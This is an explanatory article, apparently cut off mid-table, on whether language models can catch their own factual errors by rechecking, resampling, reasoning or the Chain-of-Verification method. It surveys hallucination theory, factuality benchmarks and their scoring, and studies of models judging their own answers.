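# Whether language models can catch their own factual errors by checking and rethinking their answers

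## Factual errors and repeated passes in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and all of them sometimes state falsehoods in the same fluent prose as everything else they write. Researchers call these plausible but false statements hallucinations. A web search can catch many of them. Another approach is to have the model check itself by questioning and revising a draft, answering several times, or reasoning at length before it replies. These methods run the same model again on the same question without outside evidence, so it is not obvious that they should work. How much they can help depends on how a model produces text and where its facts come from.

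### Tokens and forward passes

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce the next token, the model runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers that transform long lists of numbers called activations. Each run, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 passes.

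A language model uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one, which limits what it can compute in a single pass. Writing out intermediate results gets around this limit, because each written token becomes input to the next pass. This helps with counting letters, for example. The word DEEPSEEK can reach a model as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of its letters do not appear individually. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, and got 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, goes through the word letter by letter and reliably arrives at 1.

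The same mechanism carries mistakes forward. Once a model has written that someone was born in 1947, every later pass has 1947 in its input, even if the year is wrong.

### Parametric knowledge and rare facts

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust a model's billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. As a by-product, the weights store many facts, known as the model's parametric knowledge. A closed-book question is one the model must answer from this knowledge, without search or documents.

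Language models answer questions more accurately when the relevant fact appeared often in their training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. As that count rose from ten to ten thousand, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55%. To test whether rare questions are simply harder, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the rare questions, where the models were least accurate.

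A language model that has not learned a fact can still produce the right kind of answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. All three answers are valid dates because training text contains many dates and their form is easy to learn, but learning that form does not help the model work out a particular person's birthday.

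Kalai and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. They consider a test in which a model must label statements as valid or invalid, where half are true and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as labeled valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The rate at which the model generates false statements is then at least about twice its error rate on the test, minus some correction terms. Those terms are small when false answers far outnumber true ones (a birthday has 364 wrong dates) and when the model's probabilities match real frequencies, as pretraining encourages. For facts that follow no pattern, the theorem gives a simple lower bound. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

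The minimum error rate applies only to the pretrained model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know", so later training could in principle remove these errors.

The theorem also offers some hope for self-checking, because producing a true statement is in a sense harder than recognising one. A model may therefore reject a false date that it would itself have written. But if its weights hold no information about the date, it will also fail to tell the true date from a false one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) similarly uses information theory to argue that more computation on a fixed model only reworks what the model already contains.

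### Four ways of running more passes

The most familiar way for a model to recheck an answer is to write a visible draft and then revise it. A user or a script feeds the draft back to the model with an instruction to check it. Some methods have the model write short verification questions that each test one claim in the draft. Researchers call the process intrinsic self-correction when the same model revises its answer with no outside evidence and no hint about whether the answer was right. The draft usually stays in the input during the revision, which can make the model more likely to repeat the original mistake.

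Independent answers avoid that problem. The software asks the model the same question many times, starting fresh each time, and random token selection produces different replies. A selection method, such as majority vote, then picks one. Researchers also use these samples to measure what a model can recall given several tries. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A high pass@k is of little use to someone who cannot tell which answer is correct.

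Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, called a trace, before answering each question. They do this mostly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer. Some companies hide part or all of the trace from users, as OpenAI did with o1-preview, but the model still processes it as ordinary text. Each token feeds into the next pass, as it would in a visible draft.

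Latent computation is the work a model does in its activations, which never becomes text. Every forward pass does some of it, and extra tokens allow more, even if they carry no meaning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times, and the model still recalled more facts than it did with reasoning switched off. So when a long trace helps, it may do so partly through its content and partly by giving the model more forward passes.

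### What a check can do to an answer

When asked about Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT gave the year as 2002, but the correct year is 2001. If a check changes 2002 to 2001, it has corrected the error. If it removes the year and keeps the rest of the answer, it has dropped the error, which is possible only when an answer makes more than one claim. If the model withdraws the whole answer and replies that it does not know, it has abstained. If the draft had said 2001 and the check changed it to 2002, the check would have spoiled a correct answer.

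After checking a draft, a model may correct an error, remove it, or decline to answer. Only a correction gives the reader a true fact that the draft lacked. Removing the error or declining to answer spares the reader a falsehood, which may be very valuable, but leaves the question unanswered. Checking can also replace one wrong answer with another or withdraw a correct one.

### One hundred invented questions

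Three measures come up often. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination ratio, the term Zhao and colleagues use, is the share of all questions it answers incorrectly. The hallucination rate given no correct answer is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 30. Now imagine four separate checks, each starting from these answers. In the first, the model withdraws 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones. In the second, it attempts 20 of the questions it had declined and gets 4 right. In the third, it corrects 12 wrong answers and attempts 15 declined questions, getting 8 right. In the fourth, it corrects 5 wrong answers and changes 5 right answers to wrong ones.

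| | Right (accuracy, %) | Wrong (hallucination ratio, %) | Abstained | Hallucination rate given no correct answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30/60 = 50% | 10 |
| Withdraws answers | 35 | 15 | 50 | 15/65 = 23% | 20 |
| Attempts more | 44 | 46 | 10 | 46/56 = 82% | −2 |
| Corrects and attempts more | 60 | 25 | 15 | 25/40 = 62.5% | 35 |
| Corrects 5, spoils 5 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30/60 = 50% | 10 |

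The check that withdraws answers scores very well on both hallucination measures but lowers accuracy. The one that attempts more questions raises accuracy but also increases wrong answers by 50%. The third check leaves fewer wrong answers than the draft and 50% more right ones. Its hallucination rate among questions not answered correctly still gets worse, because the number of those questions fell by a larger proportion than the number of wrong answers. The last check changed ten answers but left every total the same, so only a question-by-question comparison would reveal the changes.

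Real models differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post on research by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on one test. The older, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but it gave wrong answers to 99% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 33% for the newer model.

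That post uses "rate of hallucination" to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions, while some leaderboards use nearly the same phrase to mean wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right.

### The main tests

The figures for those two models come from OpenAI's SimpleQA test. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe it as 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). One person wrote each question, a second answered it independently, and it stayed in only if their answers matched. The writers also had to find at least one wrong reply among four from OpenAI's own models, so the set is deliberately hard, and scores on it are a poor guide to error rates in everyday use. A grading model marks each reply correct, incorrect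 or not attempted. The reference answers also contain some errors, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) puts the share of faulty questions at about 3%.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, also found SimpleQA lopsided, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, corrected or discarded doubtful answers and kept 1,000 of the harder questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar closed-book set, FACTS Parametric. Wikipedia supports every answer in it, so the facts were probably in a model's training data.

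Long answers need another scoring method because one paragraph can mix true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits short biographies written by models into atomic facts (statements that each carry one piece of information) and computes the share that Wikipedia supports. The 2023 version of ChatGPT produced about 35 facts per biography and scored 58%. It scored 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the most obscure.

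A check that only removes claims can do very well on FActScore, which excludes biographies the model declined to write and doesn't penalize omissions. A biography with 20 true facts and 10 false ones scores 67%. Removing 8 of the false ones raises the score to 91%, and removing everything except three true facts raises it to 100%.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. It has 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models are told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as in the last column of the table. The leaderboard's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it got partly right. When the test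 came out, a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 tested.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in use since October 2026, has 3,000 questions, after the removal of those that had become too easy. The top model on its leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2, has 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. This implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it didn't get right. The very small LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 8%.

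### Why the scoring matters

Most benchmarks report only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why models still hallucinate after the later stages of training, when developers try to make them reliable. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, any answer with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Even a randomly guessed birthday is right about once in 365 tries. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit at most. On tests like the nine, a self-check that changes wrong answers to "I don't know" gains nothing, and it loses a point for every right answer it withdraws.

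They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer scores one point and not answering scores zero. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, as in AA-Omniscience.

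The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the claim about real models also assumes that developers tune their models to do well on these tests. Scoring cannot fully explain how models behave, because companies that faced much the same benchmarks in 2024 built models that behaved very differently. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions and got 61% wrong, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% and got 36% wrong.

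Kalai and colleagues want the main leaderboards to change because they think another specialised hallucination test would make little difference. Artificial Analysis has partly made this change. AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of its general index of model intelligence, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate.

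## Which errors a second look can reach

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises its answers. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. Revision spoils a share *f* of those right answers and repairs a share *r* of the rest. Accuracy after revision is then

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

The first term is the share of answers that were right and stay right, and the second is the share that were wrong and become right. Revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong, which means (1 − *a*)*r* must be greater than *af*.

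If a check repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a model that starts at 40% accuracy gains 12 points and loses 2, ending at 50%. A model that starts at 80% gains 4 points and loses 4, so its accuracy doesn't change. A model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%. The break-even accuracy is *r*/(*r* + *f*), where *r* is the share of wrong answers repaired and *f* is the share of right answers spoiled. Here it is 80%. A method that helps a weak model may therefore do nothing for a strong one, even if it repairs and spoils answers at the same rates for both.

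Repeating the check doesn't remove this limit. If both rates stayed the same, a model starting at 40% would go to 50%, then 57.5%, then 63%, and would approach but never exceed 80%. In practice the repair rate would probably fall, because the first pass catches the easiest errors. More passes also can't supply a fact that the model's weights don't contain.

To repair an answer, a model has to reject the wrong one and then produce the right one. If it rejects 60% of its wrong answers and finds the right replacement for a third of those, *r* is 0.2. For the rest of the rejected answers, the model either abstains or makes a new error. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, but rejecting a wrong birthday still leaves 364 possible dates.

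Both steps rely on the same weights that produced the error, so it's fair to ask why *r* should ever be above zero.

### Facts that are in the weights but don't come out

A second look has a real chance of correcting an error only if the fact is in the model's weights but the particular question failed to bring it out. For example, when a model is asked which band made its debut at the Boardwalk club and fails to name Oasis, the fact may be in its weights but not retrieved by that question, or the weights may hold no trace of the concert.

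Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test to tell these cases apart. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each and collected more than four million graded answers from 13 models.

They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it was trained on. In one task, the model has to complete a Wikipedia passage of about 100 words that stops just before the answer. In the other, a question replaces the last sentence of the passage. The model gets eight attempts at each task, and passes if more than half of the gradable attempts are right. Passing either task is enough for the fact to count as encoded. The researchers switched off reasoning for both tasks so that the model couldn't work the answer out from other facts.

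Their standard for knowing a fact is much stricter. The model must pass four closed-book questions. Two are direct, asking for the item that comes later in the source text (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and two are reverse, asking for the item that comes first (which band played its first gig at that venue?).

The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and even with reasoning they failed to recall 11–12%. Making models bigger mostly fixed the encoding problem. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not recall fell from 85% in the smallest version to 23% in the largest, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

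Kandpal and colleagues showed that older models do badly on facts that few training documents mention. For a model like Gemini 3 Pro, most of the difficulty with rare facts lies in recalling them after they have been encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63% of the facts it had encoded from the least-visited group, compared with 85% from the most-visited group.

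The definitions exaggerate the gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but as unknown after one failure out of four. But the strict definitions can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 recalled only 83% of its encoded facts when Calderon and colleagues counted direct questions alone. A bigger caveat is that the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they assemble training data, so we shouldn't expect models to encode 95% of facts in general.

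### Recall and recognition

Reverse questions show how much worse models can be at recalling an answer than at recognizing it among several options. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, and all but one of the other models showed a similar drop. But when Calderon and colleagues offered the right answer alongside three plausible wrong ones, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

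The multiple-choice results suggest that the models had learned the link between the band and the club, but could not always recall the band when asked about the club. A check that brings up the name "Oasis" could then succeed where the first attempt failed. Researchers had often taken the trouble with reverse questions, known as the reversal curse, to mean instead that models learn a fact in one direction only.

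In models trained to reason, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled. For facts that were not encoded, the paper gives 5–15% in a figure caption and 5–20% in the main text. Reasoning helped more where recall was weaker. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

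Calderon and colleagues considered whether reasoning helps only by making answers more varied, so that one of the eight attempts is more likely to be correct. They ruled this out as the main cause because models gave correct answers more consistently with reasoning switched on. It is harder to rule out that models work out the answer from other facts, but each question asks for a single fact and doesn't require a chain of deductions. They conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

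This is the best evidence that *r* can be well above zero with no outside help, but it doesn't measure *r*, because the models reasoned before answering rather than revising a draft. The categories also hide any losses, because a fact that a model recalls without reasoning stays in the "direct recall" group even if the model gets it wrong after reasoning. The 40–65% therefore has no matching estimate of *f*.

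### Errors that begin with a hasty "yes"

Some wrong answers occur because a model writes its answer before the facts that should support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether any US senator from New Hampshire had ever attended the University of Pennsylvania. Both models nearly always opened with "Yes" or "No", before naming anyone. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. When asked in a new session whether Hale had attended that university, GPT-4 replied that he had gone to Bowdoin College.

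The right answer to all 500 senator questions was no, and GPT-4 answered 435 of them wrongly. In new sessions, it rejected its own supporting claim in 323 of those cases, or 74%. ChatGPT made 153 errors and rejected its claim in 98 of them, or 64%. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, neither model got any wrong. The models evidently had enough information to answer correctly, but had produced "Yes" in one forward pass and then named a senator to match.

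Zhang and colleagues report a higher overall recognition rate for GPT-4, 87%, but that average includes questions about prime numbers and flight connections, which don't test remembered facts. Every claim they extracted came from a wrong answer, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The experiment shows that models can reject false claims, but it doesn't measure how often they reject true ones. The yes-or-no format also makes errors easy to correct. Once a model rejects Hale, "no" is the obvious answer, whereas a model that rejects a wrong birth year still has to find the right one.

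### How well models judge their own answers

A useful check has to accept right answers as well as reject wrong ones. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested both by sampling an answer from a model, putting the question and the answer back into its input, and asking whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability that the model assigned to (A) is called P(True).

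For the largest model tested, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This gap was wider for larger models. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them improved its judgment on short factual questions, perhaps because it could see whether the five agreed.

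Models judged their own answers less accurately than answers from elsewhere. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that it is overconfident about them. This is a problem for self-checking, where a model reviews only its own answers. The models also had trouble rejecting a whole set of options. When "none of the above" replaced one of the choices in a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell sharply, and the largest model picked that option too rarely even after seeing examples.

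"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also describes an experiment in which models were trained to predict, before generating an answer, whether they could answer a question. This score is called P(IK), for "I know". On trivia questions that the 52-billion-parameter model had not seen in training, P(IK) was higher for a question it could usually answer than for one it usually couldn't about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

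P(IK) is useful for deciding when to abstain, but it can't be used to correct errors because it doesn't assess a particular answer. Part of P(True)'s success may not show an ability to correct errors either. If you keep only the answers that a model rates highly, accuracy may rise just because the hard questions have dropped out. To correct an error, a model has to tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which is much harder than recognizing a hard question.

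An undated interim report on newer models, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found that this kind of self-knowledge is real but limited. In its main experiment, a model could either answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose ability it had seen. A model that could tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those on and raise the team's score. Eight of 11 models managed this on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on SimpleQA's factual questions. When the researchers made the factual questions multiple choice, so that the right answer was among the options, several more models succeeded.

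The models could have fallen short on SimpleQA even with some sense of what they knew, because some passed on too many questions or too few, and answers often changed between the first test and the game, mostly from right to wrong. Those changes are a warning about *f*, since merely putting a question in a different setting can spoil right answers. Still, the underlying signal was weak. The correlation between choosing to answer and having been right in the first test never exceeded 0.32, where 1 is perfect, and some of that could have come from surface cues such as question length.

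### Right answers that never appear

P(True) relies on what a model says when asked, but the model's activations may hold more information. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared these two sources in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model.

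They then scored the answers in several ways, including P(True) and the probability of the model writing that answer. Another score came from a probe, a small classifier the researchers trained to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is right. To compare the scores, they paired each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question and counted how often the right one scored higher. This avoids the problem of hard questions dropping out.

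One example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B scored six candidate answers as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
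| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On its own, the model would nearly always answer BMW. Asking it to judge each answer works better, but the resulting score, P(True), is the same for "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranks both correct answers highest.

The overall results followed the same order. P(True) beat the probability of writing an answer for every model and every type of question, and the probe beat P(True) by a relative 40% on average. The probe's advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

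For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. The share was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. The probe's usefulness is therefore limited by which answers the model produces when sampled. When the software took the most probable token at every step, 21% of the models' answers were right. Letting the probe pick from 1,000 answers raised this to 24%, and it would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

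The researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 questions with known answers. A model asked to check its draft has no such tool, so using a probe isn't self-correction in the ordinary sense. Calderon and colleagues also offer a less mysterious explanation for this hidden knowledge, which is that the model may produce the facts readily enough in the right context. Either way, a model can hold enough information to identify an answer as correct even though it would almost never write that answer.

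### Is checking a fact easier than recalling it?

In mathematics, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of a large number can take a long search, but multiplying them to check is quick. No similar calculation can check someone's birthday. Researchers call the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it checks them the generation-verification gap, and they disagree about whether it exists for facts.

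In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 answers to each question from a model and had the same model rate them. They then measured how much more accurate the answers that passed this filter were than the full set. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that the models answered from memory, this gap was below one percentage point for every size of Qwen2, an open model family from Alibaba. The largest version started at 41% and gained 0.3 points.

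The same method worked well on some other tasks. Medium-sized and large models improved on mathematics problems. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen2 model's score from 9% to about 26%, but the smaller ones gained nothing. Song and colleagues argue that checking adds little on factual questions because a model either learned a fact in training or didn't. The findings on recall suggest that this explanation is too simple, but when Song and colleagues directly tested models filtering their own answers to factual questions, the gain was close to zero.

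*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had models choose the best of several answers they had written themselves. On nearly 18,000 trivia questions, the answers GPT-4 Turbo chose were correct 80.1% of the time, compared with 79.9% for answers picked at random from the same set. Across 14 models, accuracy fell by one percentage point on average, but one small model's 17-point drop accounts for all of that loss. The other 13 gained 0.2 points on average, and the largest gain was 3.2 points.

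They then made the choice easier by replacing the wrong answers with correct answers to other questions. The models now did much better at choosing than at answering. So how hard it is to check a fact depends heavily on how plausible the wrong answers are, and a model's own mistakes are hard to catch because it already finds them plausible.

The strongest evidence that checking a fact is easier than producing it comes from Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them faded more slowly. Checking may therefore still catch a model's errors about facts it has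 half learned or half lost.

They found similar patterns in large commercial models. On basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted a right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each version separately. It will accept only the right score in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the rest, it will accept both or neither.

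That's much better than a coin flip, but someone else has supplied the right score. If a model drafted answers to 100 questions, got 50 right, and judged its own answers as well as it judged the scores it was given, it would reject 10 right answers and 44 wrong ones. Withdrawing them all would leave 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones. That would cut wrong answers by 88%, but accuracy across the 100 questions would fall by ten percentage points. To raise accuracy, the model would have to find the right score for more than ten of the 54 withdrawn questions. Assuming that it judges its own answers equally well is also generous, since Kadavath and colleagues found that models judge their own answers less well than other people's.

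These studies conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues tested models on their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers and did not test whether models could improve their own. Results also depend on how well the training data covered a topic. The commercial models were better at checking facts than recalling them mainly when coverage was moderate. They failed at both when there was too little data and succeeded at both when there was plenty, so a test with few moderately covered facts will show hardly any difference between checking and recall.

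Raising the reasoning effort did not close the gap. Accuracy stayed roughly the same for both producing and checking answers, and OpenAI's models became more willing to accept both right and wrong statements. This doesn't contradict the large gains that Calderon and colleagues found, since they compared reasoning with no reasoning. A model may also have few associations that lead it to a basketball score.

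Outdated answers are especially hard for a check to catch. When Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a new answer to one of the invented questions, the models started giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. Similarly, when tested on real pop charts, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

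## Drafting, questioning and revising: the Chain-of-Verification method

A language model that puts a wrong name in a list often gets the facts right when asked about that person alone. In 2023, ChatGPT included Michael Bloomberg in a list of politicians born in New York, though he was born in Boston, and it did better when asked short questions about one politician at a time. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, based a method on this difference. The model writes a draft, generates questions about it, answers them and then rewrites the draft, using only knowledge learned in training.

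### The four steps

Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the method with a request to name some politicians born in New York. The model first answers as it normally would, and its draft names Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.

In the second step, the model reads the request and the draft and writes verification questions in its own wording, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" When the draft is prose rather than a list, the questions test individual claims. For example, a sentence that dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848 might lead to a question about when the war started and ended.

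The model then answers its questions, giving Chicago as Clinton's birthplace, Queens as Trump's and Boston as Bloomberg's. Finally, it uses the draft and these answers to write a new list, which keeps Trump and leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg.

Each step is another prompt to the same model. Most of the experiments used Llama 65B, a Meta model that was not trained to follow instructions, so the prompts included worked examples for it to imitate. In the biography experiments, the prompt for the last step falsely presented the model's own verification answers as coming "from another source", which may make the model more likely to change its draft.

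### Keeping the draft out of view

If the list naming Clinton is still in the model's context when it answers a question about her birthplace, the model is more likely to repeat "New York". Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared four versions of the method, which differ mainly in what the context includes when the model answers.

| Version | Input when answering a verification question | When the model compares the answers with the draft |
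|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the other questions and earlier answers | While rewriting |
| Two-step | The other questions and earlier answers, but no draft | While rewriting |
| Factored | Only that question | While rewriting |
| Factor+revise | Only that question | In a separate prompt for each claim, before rewriting |

In the joint version, the model writes its verification questions and answers together, after the draft. In the two-step version, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, but a mistake in one answer can still influence the next. In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt, which takes more runs, though they can happen in parallel.

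Factor+revise adds a step in which the model compares each original statement with its verification question and answer, then labels the statement consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. The model then rewrites the text from the consistent parts.

This comparison can make a true claim look false if the verification question is about a different event, as an example in the paper shows. The draft mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845, and the model answers "1836" to a verification question about when Texas seceded from Mexico. Dhuliawala and colleagues say the model should detect an inconsistency here, but both dates are right, because Texas was an independent republic in between.

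Hiding the draft also doesn't help much if the question repeats the claim. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the same wrong answer as the draft. When asked for Fumio Kishida's date of birth, ChatGPT correctly said 29 July 1957, but it said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, and in the same reply placed his birth at a hospital in Washington, D.C.

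Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open and yes-or-no questions on lists drawn from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. They measured precision, the share of listed items that are right. In the factored version, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. In the joint version, it was 0.15 with both. The test had only 55 questions, so a gap of 0.03 is weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense, because omitting a claim from the question makes no difference when the model can still see it in the draft.

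*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapts the factored version to mathematics, again to stop a model from repeating its original reasoning when it checks a solution.

### Results on Llama 65B

The first test used 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with answers from Wikidata, a public database. Each question had around 600 right answers, but Llama 65B's drafts averaged 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones, a precision (the share of names that were right) of 0.17. The joint version raised precision to 0.29, the factored version to 0.32 and the two-step version to 0.36. On the harder Wikipedia lists, the factored version raised precision from 0.12 to 0.22.

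The second kind of test used 418 closed-book questions from MultiSpanQA, each asking for several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. The score, F1, combines precision with recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave. F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.46 with the joint version and to 0.48 with the factored one.

Dhuliawala and colleagues scored biographies with FActScore. Llama 65B's score rose from 55.9% to 60.8% with the joint version, 63.7% with the factored version and 71.4% with factor+revise. This put it ahead of ChatGPT, at 58.7%, and PerplexityAI, a service that searches the web, at 61.6%. PerplexityAI still did better on very rare facts.

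In all these tests, the versions that hid the draft beat the joint version. The explicit comparison in factor+revise then raised FActScore by more than hiding the draft had.

A model's answers to its own verification questions can be more accurate than its draft. On the Wikidata lists, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but Llama answered about 70% of its verification questions about individual names correctly. The original question gives a city and asks for people, while the verification question gives a person and asks for a city, and models often recall a fact better in one direction than in the other. A request for a list also leads the model to keep adding names after it has run out of correct ones.

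Plain chain of thought didn't have the same effect. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested it on a different model, Llama 2 70B Chat, by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. On the Wikidata lists, correct names rose from 0.55 to 0.75 per question, but wrong ones rose from 3.93 to 8.92. F1 on MultiSpanQA fell from 0.20 to 0.17, and FActScore barely changed. The same phrase had eliminated every error on the senator questions that Zhang and colleagues used, where models had gone wrong by saying "yes" before naming anyone. A list doesn't begin with that kind of commitment, and thinking step by step doesn't make a model go back and question the names it has written.

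### How much of the gain is deletion

Precision, like FActScore, can rise when a revision only deletes items. The published averages can be used to estimate how many right and wrong items remained after each revision.

| Test and version | Right items, draft → final | Wrong items, draft → final |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists, two-step (per question) | 0.59 → 0.38 (−36%) | 2.95 → 0.68 (−77%) |
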